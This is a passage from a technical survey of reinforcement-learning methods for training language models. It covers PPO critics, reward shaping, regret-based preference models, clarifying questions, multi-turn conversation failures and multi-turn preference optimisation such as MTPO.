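Wang and colleagues attribute PPO's trouble to what they call the "tail effect". They plotted the critic's estimates along correct and incorrect answers and found that the curves overlapped until the last few tokens, so the estimates did not show which earlier steps had led to a correct answer. Once the estimate for a correct answer rose towards 1, the reward minus the estimate was close to zero, so the final tokens received almost no credit.

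Once an answer is settled, the remaining tokens should have an advantage near zero, like the punctuation after "Paris" in the earlier example, so vanishing credit at the end is not itself a fault. The fault is that the critic's estimates barely change until late in a successful answer. Before then, each token receives roughly the reward minus the estimate at the prompt, which is SPPO's own advantage. This explains why the critic adds little, but not why PPO does worse than no training. The final reward also can't have faded on its way back to the early tokens, because these PPO runs used λ = 1.

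SPPO also trains its critic with a different loss, binary cross-entropy, which suits a yes-or-no outcome. To check whether this explained the gains, Wang and colleagues trained token-level PPO's critic with the same loss. This version was as unstable as ordinary PPO, and they stopped both runs at 500 steps because performance was collapsing. The loss alone therefore does not explain the gains, but they did not test whether a better-trained token-level critic would have matched SPPO.

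### Why critics fail on long answers

Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) had already shown how much the critic's training matters. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, they found that PPO's answers to mathematics problems became much shorter and less accurate soon after training began, and they traced this to two common practices.

Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model. The reward model has learned to score only finished responses, and it tends to give lower scores to less complete text. The copied critic's estimate therefore rises as the response goes on, so each token seems to improve the response. GAE adds up these apparent gains from each token onwards, which gives early tokens the largest totals. Training then favours early tokens over later ones, and the model's responses get shorter.

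Developers also commonly set λ to 0.95, a value that worked well in video games and simulated robotics, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. In a language model's response, the reward arrives only at the end, and its weight shrinks by 5% for each token before that, so a token 100 places earlier receives about 0.6% of it. If the critic's training targets use the same λ, the critic mostly learns to match its own estimates for later tokens.

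The ByteDance team's remedy, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on responses from a fixed policy, using the actual final rewards as targets. During the main training, the critic uses λ = 1 while the policy still uses λ = 0.95. Accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition, rose from 5.6% to 49.0%, and the full gain required both changes.

Yuan and colleagues argue that using a different λ for the policy than for the critic adds no bias, whatever the critic predicts. Their derivation shows this only for the critic's estimate at the current token, which acts as a baseline. When λ is below 1, the formula also includes the critic's estimates for later tokens, which depend on the token the model chose, so errors in them still bias the policy.

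*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, reduces this problem by raising λ for longer responses:

λ = 1 − 1/(α·l),

where l is the length in tokens and α is a constant that developers choose. For long responses, the final reward then reaches the first token with a weight of about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. At α = 1, that is 37%. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, VAPO scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5 for plain PPO and about 50 for DAPO, a critic-free method related to GRPO.

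VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO is the largest reported success for a token-level critic, but the two methods also differ in other ways. VAPO combines seven techniques, including an extra term that directly imitates correct answers. A later comparison varied only the advantage estimates and found a much smaller benefit. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 50.39 on six mathematics benchmarks with VC-PPO and 50.22 with GRPO.

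### Is the problem the framing or the critic?

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how well PPO's critic judges unfinished solutions. At each step of a solution, they had the model write 256 continuations and treated the share that reached the correct answer as the true value. A 7B model's critic eventually came within 0.05 of this value 65% of the time. But for most of training, it performed close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

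The critics had looked good on a standard check because they explained 70–90% of the variance in rewards, which a critic can do largely by separating easy problems from hard ones. Credit assignment requires the harder distinction between good and bad steps within the same problem.

VinePPO replaces the critic with more sampling. At each step, the model writes nine continuations, and the share that are correct serves as a rough but unbiased estimate of the value. If six of nine continuations are correct before a step and eight of nine are correct after it, every token in the step receives an advantage of 8/9 − 6/9 ≈ 0.22.

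Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a 1.1B and a 7B model on two sets of mathematics problems. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's on the 1.1B model and twice as long on the 7B model. But it needed far fewer updates, so on the harder problem set it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on the 1.1B model and two-thirds of the time on the 7B model.

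The VinePPO paper attributes the gain to better value estimates, on the grounds that everything else in the two methods was the same. But the estimates also enter the advantage formula differently. The paper's PPO used λ = 1, so each advantage depended on the outcome of one response, while VinePPO averages over nine possible endings. VinePPO can do this safely because its estimates are accurate, whereas a biased critic used in the same way would bias the training.

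Another approach lets the critic reason. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, suspected that ordinary critics fail because they must produce a number in a single pass. Theoretical work shows that some value functions require more sequential computation than one pass can provide, but this is a worst-case result and may not apply to mathematics problems. In their tests, critics from 0.6B to 14B parameters had similar errors, and results varied widely between repeated runs.

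The generative critic first writes an analysis of the partial solution, then gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the size and recent average reward of the model being trained, because the chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. GPT-5, which is far better at math, had a mean squared error of 0.129 when prompted to make these estimates, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8B critic.

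The generative critic picked the best of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance. The 8B Qwen3 model trained with it averaged 51.90 on the six benchmarks, ahead of 50.39 for VC-PPO, 50.22 for GRPO and 49.93 for RLOO. Repeated runs confirmed the lead over GRPO and VC-PPO. Each update took about 2.1 times as much computation as with standard PPO, and since the methods were compared at the same number of training steps, the results don't show that the critic is the best use of the extra computation.

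*LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) makes the critic's task easier by giving it information the policy lacks, such as the correct answer. At λ = 1 this does not bias training if the extra information does not depend on the token the model is about to choose. A reference answer and other responses to the same prompt meet this condition, but the rest of the current response does not.

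They trained 4B models in four settings, and the informed critic gave the highest training reward in all of them. In one setting, the task was to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, and the informed critic received three other responses and their rewards. An ordinary critic did slightly worse on this task than GRPO's group average, while the informed critic did better than both. The gain was largest on multi-turn Sudoku, where the informed critic received the finished grid. Each result averages only two or three runs, and the critics required computation that the group-average method did not.

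Venkatraman and colleagues also point out that RLOO's baseline is already a very simple informed critic, one that ignores the current text. Their second method, TETHER, mixes it with an ordinary critic's estimate:

baseline = (1 − ρ) · (average reward of the other responses) + ρ · V(s_t).

The method starts at ρ = 0 and, after each batch, adjusts ρ to the mixture that would have predicted the rewards best. It did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. Compared with the group average, it did better on two tasks, the same on a third, and worse on Sudoku.

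Most of the disagreement is therefore about the quality of the critic. At λ = 1, the two framings differ only in noise, and in the comparisons by Shan and colleagues and by Venkatraman and colleagues, better value estimates coincided with better policies. SPPO is consistent with this, since it succeeds by giving its critic an easier quantity to estimate. Even so, the critic's estimates had a correlation of only 0.64 with the model's actual success rates.

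Many of the failures that researchers blamed on token-level treatment occurred when λ was too low. Venkatraman and colleagues tried λ = 0.999888, which preserves 40% of the final reward over 8,192 tokens, and found that it clearly outperformed λ = 1 on a set of reasoning tasks. At λ = 0.95, almost none of the reward would remain over that distance. Studies that compared only 0.95 and 1 could easily have concluded that the critic's later estimates were useless.

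Even so, treating a response as one action is still a sensible default for preference-based fine-tuning. Good critics take a lot of compute, and in the most controlled comparison they beat GRPO by less than 2 points. All the evidence for them comes from tasks whose answers a program can check, and mostly from long solutions in which one wrong step can ruin the result. Ahmadian and colleagues worked with preference data and short responses, where a critic can help less.

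### Denser rewards with the same goal

Developers can also change the rewards themselves, so that some arrive before the end of the response. The danger is that the model will learn to collect the intermediate rewards instead of writing a good response. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of extra reward is always safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with Φ = 0 once the episode is over. Then add

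F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Over a whole episode, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only −Φ(s₁) is left, and this is the same for every response to a given prompt.

Suppose a model must answer 17 + 25 in three tokens: two digits and an end marker. The original reward is 1 for 42 and 0 for anything else. Let the potential be 0.4 at the prompt, 0.8 after a first digit of 4, 1 after "42", and 0 after any wrong digit or the end marker. With γ = 1, the shaped rewards are as follows.

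| Answer | First digit | Second digit | End marker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 43 | +0.4 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 32 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Each total is 0.4 lower than before, so the correct answer still leads by 1, but the penalty now comes at the wrong digit. A bonus that does not cancel can change which answer earns the most reward. If every token earned 0.4, the correct three-token answer would total 2.2, while a wrong answer padded to six tokens would total 2.4.

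If the potential is the critic's estimate V, the shaped reward is exactly δ_t from the GAE formula. A critic and a set of shaped rewards therefore supply the same information in two ways, and both are only as useful as the underlying estimates. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that training will find it any sooner.

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) takes token rewards from a model trained with DPO. Its method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), gives each token a reward proportional to log(π_DPO/π_ref), which is how much DPO changed the token's log-probability. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards, the usual KL penalty, and a small reward model's score for the whole response. If DPO had found the optimal policy, the token rewards would be a shaped version of the true reward, with V* as the potential.

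"DPO Meets PPO" also argues that token rewards make the best response much easier to find. With two possible tokens at each of ten positions, a learner that sees only total scores may have to try all 1,024 responses. If an expert model gives the best response a probability of at least 1/4, and the learner sees the expert's log-probability for each token, eight tries are enough. But this learner receives exact information about every token, whereas RTO has to infer its token rewards from comparisons between whole responses.

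Zhong and colleagues trained an 8B Llama 3 model on a large set of preference data. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses, RTO won 27.0% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 19.5% for PPO and 17.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, RTO scored 20.3% and PPO 16.2% after a correction for style. RTO also matched PPO with only an eighth of the data.

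These gains on preference data are substantial, but they don't isolate the effect of denser rewards because the total reward for a response also differed. PPO optimised the score of a single 8B reward model, while RTO combined a 1B reward model with an 8B DPO model. Combining two imperfect models may have made the reward harder to exploit.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, instead divided a single reward model's score among tokens. They estimated each token's contribution with SHAP and LIME, two methods that hide parts of a text and measure how the score changes. They did not expect this to improve the final policy, since they treat it as a form of potential-based shaping. The results were mixed. For a 7B model trained on helpfulness data, the win rate against the model before reinforcement learning rose from 48.7% with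 a single final reward to 54.0% with SHAP and 54.4% with LIME. For a 3B model trained on a different dataset, it fell from 57.6% to 53.8% with SHAP and rose to 59.2% with LIME. Tuning the mixture of token scores on validation data produced win rates between 51.1% and 64.8% on that dataset, depending on which scores were included.

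## What does a reward model trained on single responses capture?

The methods in the last section all take a reward model's score as given and differ in how they use it. Whether that score is short-sighted depends on whether the raters considered only the text of each reply or also how the conversation would continue. If raters think ahead, even one-step training can favour a clarifying question, as the football example showed.

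### Two models of how people choose

To learn rewards from people's choices, researchers must assume something about how people choose. They usually state this assumption for segments, which are sequences of one or more actions. In a conversation, an action is a complete response, so a standard preference pair compares two segments of length one.

Most work assumes that people add up the rewards inside each segment. This sum is the partial return. Writing Σ₁r and Σ₂r for the sums in two segments, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

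P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(Σ₁r − Σ₂r).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each segment falls short of the best available behaviour. This shortfall is the segment's regret:

regret = Σ_t [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)] = −Σ_t A*(s_t, a_t).

Here V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, this time without a KL penalty, and Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a there. Their difference, A* = Q* − V*, is the optimal advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The choice formula becomes

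P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

For example, an agent might lose 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the first formula predicts that people will prefer each segment 50% of the time. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret formula therefore predicts that people will prefer the steps towards the goal 98% of the time.

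The two models also differ in how they account for luck. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but it was still a bad bet, so it has positive regret. If annotators judged by regret, luck would not affect their choices, and random user replies would not bias DPO when it compares whole conversations.

The models agree when two segments start from the same state, have deterministic transitions and end the episode. This is the case for a response that ends the conversation, but the models differ when the conversation continues.

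### Three ways to rate the football question

For the question about the highest-paid football player, answering at once led to an average outcome of 0.8, and asking which sport the user meant led to 0.95. Suppose now that the reward arrives only when the conversation ends. V* is 0.95, so the optimal advantage is 0 for the question and −0.15 for the direct answer. (The earlier figure of −0.015 compared the direct answer with a policy that nearly always answers, not with the best choice.)

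Raters could compare the two responses in at least three ways. Suppose that to raters who judge by appearance, a complete answer looks worth 1 point and a question 0.

| What the rater judges | Direct answer | Question | Chance of preferring the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward within the turn | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | −0.15 | 0 | 54% |
| Appearance | 1 | 0 | 27% |

If raters count only the reward within the turn, the reward model learns to score both responses equally, and one-step training doesn't change the language model's behavior. Training on the whole conversation would help because it would include the reward at the end.

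If raters judge by regret, the reward model learns a gap of 0.15 in favour of the question. This gap corresponds to raters preferring the question 54% of the time, a weak preference that is detectable with enough comparisons. At β = 0.05, one-step training multiplies the odds of asking by e^(0.15/0.05), or about 20. A model that asked 10% of the time before training would ask 69% of the time afterwards, even though its training never included a second turn.

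If raters judge responses by appearance, one-step training makes the model less likely to ask questions before answering. Adding up the scores over a conversation does not fix this, because the scores still lack the information that the raters left out. Answering directly earns 1 point, plus another for the corrected answer in 40% of conversations, for an average of 1.4. Asking first earns 0 for the question and 1 for the answer that follows, for a total of 1.

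### When one-step training is already far-sighted

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that developers of chat models may already have been training on preferences that follow regret. Developers typically fit a function to people's choices and call it a reward, but if those choices follow regret, the function that fits is the optimal advantage. The response with the highest optimal advantage is by definition the best one for the rest of the conversation, so picking it requires no further planning.

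The result also holds if a developer treats these advantages as rewards and trains over many turns. The best response in every state scores 0 and worse ones score less, so the highest possible total is 0, which a policy reaches by giving the best response each time. Later scores can't make up for a lower score now, so the discount factor doesn't change which policy is best. The advantage is the original reward after potential-based shaping, with V* as the potential.

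The same procedure is harder to justify under partial return. The learned score is then an immediate reward, and training on one response at a time sets γ to 0 across turns. Knox and colleagues call this "an unexplained decision" for systems such as ChatGPT, which people use for conversations. The preference data can't be used to choose γ, because discounting affects only rewards after the first step and a segment with one response has none.

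Both interpretations lead to the same code, which Knox and colleagues agree works remarkably well. The difference matters once a developer extends training to several turns. If the scores are immediate rewards, adding them up accounts for later rewards that single-response training ignores. If they are advantages, adding them up has no benefit in principle and makes training sensitive to the scores' zero point.

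Comparisons determine only the difference between two scores. The question and the direct answer could score 0 and −0.15, or they could score −1 and −1.15. Suppose the best response in every state scores −1. Asking and then answering totals −2. The direct answer scores −1.15, plus another −1 in the 40% of conversations that need a correction, for an average total of −1.55. The direct answer now has the higher average total because it leads to fewer turns. Positive scores would instead reward the model for prolonging the conversation.

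Knox and colleagues found this effect in small gridworlds. In 90 of them, they shifted the learned scores so that the best action in every state scored 0. Taking the highest-scoring action then worked as well as running reinforcement learning on the scores. Such a shift is impractical for text because it requires the score of the best possible response to every prompt. Without the shift, the two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. Knox and colleagues correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of these, based on whether the agent could collect a positive total by moving in a loop. Where it could, the policy with the highest total never finished the task.

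Using the learned advantages as rewards also helped a standard learning algorithm find good policies faster than it did with the true reward. In the published version of the paper, Knox and colleagues (2024) add that taking the highest-scoring action directly worked even better.

A program generated all the preferences in these tests using the regret formula. The results therefore show what happens if people judge by regret, but not whether people actually judge that way.

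### Do people judge by regret?

The human evidence comes from the 2022 study, in which Knox and colleagues recruited people online to compare short stretches of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep and lost a small amount on most moves. Participants learned these payoffs and played the game before making any comparisons. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

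The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person actually made, so the regret model still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position than it started in, which partial return can't explain.

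The researchers also learned reward functions from the preferences. With small samples, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model did. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving.

Evidence that people look ahead on a map is only weak evidence that they do so when rating chatbot text, because the tasks differ. The participants knew the true payoffs and could see the whole map, whereas a rater often knows neither what the user wants nor what the best possible reply would be. The game was also deterministic, so the study could not distinguish people who judge decisions from people who judge outcomes. Most importantly, the study compared regret with partial return and did not test whether people go by length, confidence or tone, which are more likely alternatives when people rate text.

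Regret assumes that the best behaviour follows a segment, but a rater may expect something worse, and that forecast can also be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy allow for this in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), where people judge a segment by its bootstrapped return. This is the reward within the segment plus the value the person expects from the state where it ends, written V(s_T) in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). Suppose a rater thinks that the chatbot will use the answer to its football question correctly only 80% of the time and will otherwise fail completely. The rater then values the question at 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and prefers the direct answer. If the chatbot really is that unreliable, the rater is right, and a rater who imagined a perfect continuation would give worse advice.

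Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, build a similar idea into training. They measure regret by comparing the best achievable value with the value expected under the policy that produced the text. They report better results than existing methods on mathematical reasoning and human preference data. They support the claim that people judge this way with psychological research on how people imagine future outcomes and compare events with alternatives. Better training results are only indirect evidence of what raters of chatbot replies are thinking.

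Raters' habits can also change. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to steer people towards particular preference models in a similar driving game. Showing people each segment's regret or partial return brought their choices close to the target model, as did training them to follow it. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some models and settings but not others. Participants trained to follow one of the models did not conform to it at all when they moved to a new domain, possibly because the task was tiring.

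Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that language-model training mostly uses single-step decisions, which effectively removes the difference between preference models. This is true of the training algorithm, but the labels can still differ, as the football table shows. Developers could therefore change what a reward model captures without changing the algorithm. For instance, they could ask raters which reply would leave the user better off in the end, though raters would still have to guess the rest of the conversation.

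### Labels from simulated later turns

Zhang and colleagues simulated the rest of the conversation before scoring a clarifying question, so no one had to guess how it would turn out. They used factual questions that several annotators had answered, and treated each distinct answer as a different user's intention. Simulated users, one for each intention, replied to every candidate clarifying question, and the language model then gave each user a final answer. The candidate's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. The researchers turned these scores into preference pairs and trained on them with ordinary DPO.

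For comparison, they had an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, label the same candidate questions. The training method was also the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the labels. The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that were right with the share of expected answers it found.

| Labels used for DPO | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
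|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning on examples only) | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Outcome after the user's reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Outcome labels beat the reward model's labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which Zhang and colleagues summarise as a 5% improvement. The reward model's labels clearly helped only one of the three models. The scores of a reward model trained on single responses evidently give little information about which clarifying question will be useful. One would expect them to give more if the raters had judged accurately by regret.

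Some of the gain may come from the simulated user, which had access to the target answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still include hints. This might help explain why Llama 2's F1 also rose from 31.0 to 38.3 on questions with only one meaning, where there was nothing to clarify.

All the systems in the table always ask a question. In a further experiment, the model could also answer directly, and ties went to the direct answer to avoid needless questions. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the model recognised questions that had one meaning and that it could answer correctly without help. They report a 3% improvement over existing methods. With Llama 2, accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 60.1% for a prompting method, 57.7% for a separately trained classifier and 55.4% for random choices.

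The classifier matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous better than Zhang and colleagues' model did (59.0% to 53.7%). Zhang and colleagues explain that their model learned not to ask when it could not make good use of the reply. This is sensible, since the value of asking depends on what the model can do next. But asking selectively lost most of the benefit of asking. Llama 2 scored 24.3 when it asked selectively, 32.8 when it always asked and 21.4 when it never asked.

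In sequential decision-making terms, each outcome label is an estimate of the first response's Q-value, obtained using the current model and a simulated user, but the training algorithm is still one-step. The experiment covers only short factual answers and a single round of clarification, where two turns are enough to see the result.

### Getting lost in conversation

Early mistakes can do more damage in longer exchanges. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as coding, arithmetic and summarising, into pieces. In one example, a simulated user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and reveals only in later messages how many snowballs Jay makes per hour, how many Jay needs and how quickly they melt.

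The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces over several messages than when it came in one message. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces together as a list, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Performance fell even when the information was split across only two messages, and the two reasoning models in the test did no better than the others.

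Most of the loss was in consistency. Each model attempted each task ten times. Its score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Looking for causes, Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a complete solution before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on their earlier attempts. Long answers probably made this worse by adding more assumptions.

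Repeating the user's information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces of information in one list and 59.1 when they arrived one at a time. Restating everything in a final message raised the lower score to 76.6. That message held the same information as the list, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the conversation before it.

Later models still show the problem, though the size of the gap depends on the test. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare a model's reply at the end of a conversation with the same model's reply to the same question asked alone. A win rate of 50% would mean no loss; GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third. This drop is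 less clear evidence, because follow-up questions may be harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same kind of decline on questions that require combining several facts, and it persisted when the model could search for documents.

### How much comes from the reward, and how much from the data?

Rewards that ignore later turns could explain the premature first answer, which can look better to a rater than a question. They do not explain GPT-4o's failure after the final restatement. Nothing follows the last response, so myopic and far-sighted policies have the same objective there, and a one-step reward for correct answers would already favour getting it right.

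The late failure more likely happens because models have had little practice recovering from their own mistakes. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "contextual inertia" for models' tendency to stick to earlier reasoning even after the user has corrected it. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each final answer with the response before it. The two were usually very similar, and about equally similar whether the final answer was right or wrong. The models were apparently carrying their earlier reasoning forward without checking whether it still applied.

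They also had GPT-4o trace the source of wrong final answers. It attributed between 70% and 90% of them to earlier responses that were wrong or misleading, and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. These figures cover only problems that the model usually solved when it had all the information at once. This selection excludes problems that were too hard for the model, but it also raises the share of errors that can be traced to the conversation.

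Their remedy trains only the final response. They collect conversations in which the model does worse than it would with the full information in one message. GRPO then rewards a final response for being correct and for being one that the original model would be likely to write if it had received the full information at once. For a response m with n tokens, this second reward is

R_s = [Π_t π_ref(m_t | full information, m_1 … m_{t−1})]^(1/n),

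the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The method outperformed standard fine-tuning, and training on mathematics also improved multi-turn coding. It worked even without a program to check the answers. Because the earlier turns are fixed and the reward covers one response, this is still a contextual bandit, but one whose contexts include conversations that have gone wrong.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, obtained a similar result by having a model teach itself. The teacher copy receives all the information at once, and the student copy learns to match it while receiving the information over several turns. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance, so they already had the ability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also do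 not think models lack the ability, but they attribute the failure to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it.

*TurnWise* directly tests how data affects preference training. Graf and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with DPO on its usual, mainly single-turn preference data, then repeated the training with synthetic conversations added. In each added pair, the preferred response came from a stronger model than the rejected one, so the labels contained no information about later turns. With 20,000 extra conversations, the model's win rate against its own single-turn replies rose from 35.0% to 44.2%, while its scores on single-turn tests of knowledge and instruction-following barely changed.

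This is good evidence that multi-turn data helps even when the reward stays myopic, but not that a myopic reward is sufficient, because the benchmark could not have measured the benefit of a longer-horizon reward. Each conversation ended with a question that made sense by itself, another model had written the earlier replies, and the judge scored only the last response. A model therefore would have gained nothing from asking a useful question at the start.

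The remedy also depends on the kind of conversation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues included cases in which the user first gives complete but incorrect information and corrects it later. The model has no reason to ask anything at the start of these conversations, so it can only learn to recover. When the user has left something out, as in the football question, a model that recovers well has still given a wrong answer and used up one of the user's turns. To discourage that first guess, the labels must reflect what happens after it.

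## How can whole conversations be compared and trained on?

Developers have to let a conversation continue to learn what its first response leads to. Many avoid this by training only on the last turn. They take a recorded conversation, treat everything up to the user's final message as the prompt, and compare two versions of the response that follows. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regressing the Relative Future* that the original DPO experiments handled a set of multi-turn dialogues this way.

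With this shortcut, an early response never gets credit for what follows it, because training changes only the last one. The earlier responses in the training data were also usually written by another model, whereas a deployed model has to continue from its own. This mismatch between training inputs and deployment inputs is called covariate shift, and it tends to grow with the length of the conversation. If 5% of a model's responses contain a mistake, about 19% of its histories at the fifth turn contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). A model trained on clean recordings has had little practice continuing from histories with mistakes. Gao and colleagues suspect that this is why models rarely ask for missing information and struggle to correct themselves.

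The two problems need different remedies. A developer can train on the model's own conversation histories and still ignore everything after the current turn, or can account for the rest of the conversation while training on histories that another model wrote.

### Preferences between finished conversations

The most direct alternative is to hold two complete conversations and ask which was better. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) do this in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, using a method called Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO). Their reason, like that of Zhang and colleagues, is that a clarifying question is hard to judge before the user has replied.

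MTPO also drops the assumption that every conversation has a score. Instead, a preference model estimates P(x ≻ x′), the probability that finished conversation x beats finished conversation x′. This model can represent preferences that scores cannot. Suppose raters prefer style A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal, so a policy that always uses A scores the same as any other, even though it loses to C in 70% of comparisons.

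Without a score to maximise, the aim becomes a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

To work out which turns helped, Lang and colleagues define a Q-function for preferences:

Q(s, a) = E[P(finished conversation ≻ π′) − α · (KL penalties from here on)].

The expectation is over the ways the conversation could continue after response a in state s, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent π′ starts from the beginning of the conversation, not from s, so even the best response available in s can have a low Q if the conversation has already gone badly enough to lose to most other conversations.

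In training, the opponent is the current policy itself. Each round changes the policy according to

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)^(αη) · π_old(a|s)^(1−αη) · exp(η · Q(s, a)),

where η is the size of the step. The new policy is a blend of the reference policy and the old one, tilted towards responses that lead to winning conversations. Lang and colleagues prove that this converges to the equilibrium when the policy is a table with an exact Q for every state. The version for language models uses a policy gradient and a critic that gives one value per turn, and the proof does not cover it.

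A strategy can win most comparisons without having the best average outcome. In the football example, asking first is worth 0.95 to every user, while answering at once is worth 1.0 to 60% of users and 0.5 to the rest. If the judge always picks the conversation with the better outcome, the direct answer wins 60% of the time, and always answering directly is the Nash equilibrium. A judge who is less certain about small differences, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, would prefer asking first about 54% of the time. So whether MTPO learns to ask depends on whether the judge's preferences reflect how much better one conversation is than the other.

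Lang and colleagues tested the method on Education Dialogue, a simulation in which one model teaches a topic to another. The student has a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activity, which the teacher must discover. Google's Gemini Ultra judged pairs of conversations against a written description of good teaching. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method named in each row, for two sizes of T5, an older Google model.

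| Comparison | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on whole conversations against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 93–95% |
| MTPO against RLHF on whole conversations | 71.2% | 86.1% |

(The MTPO rows use a variant that estimates Q with a blend of the current and reference policies. One cell is a range because the paper's two figures for that comparison don't add up to 100%.)

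One of the baselines trained on single turns, but labelled each pair of responses by continuing both to the end of the conversation, much as Zhang and colleagues did with clarifying questions. In a fuller comparison with a smaller judge, this baseline did no better than one whose judge only estimated each response's effect on the conversation. RLHF on whole conversations beat both about 60% of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that labels from simulated futures go out of date as training changes the policy, because they measure what the old policy would have done next. This matters more in a lesson of ten or more turns than in Zhang and colleagues' two-turn exchanges.

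In the second test, a model played a car dealer trying to sell at the highest price. When the methods received feedback directly from the simulation, ordinary reinforcement learning on the price earned an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO, which saw only preferences, earned 57.1. When the methods first had to learn from a fixed set of preferences, MTPO earned 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. The preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so MTPO's lead can't come from handling preferences that scores can't express. Lang and colleagues think the preference model may have generalised better than the reward model.

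These experiments are a proof of concept from 2024, with models that were small even then. Gemini Ultra both supplied the training preferences and judged the results in the table, so the win rates measure how well each method matched its preferences. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe agreement with the judge as the goal.

### DPO over several turns

DPO would take less compute to train on pairs of finished conversations, since it needs neither a critic nor a preference model. But the user's replies are random, and DPO credits the model for results that came from lucky replies. Two methods from 2024 address this problem in different ways.

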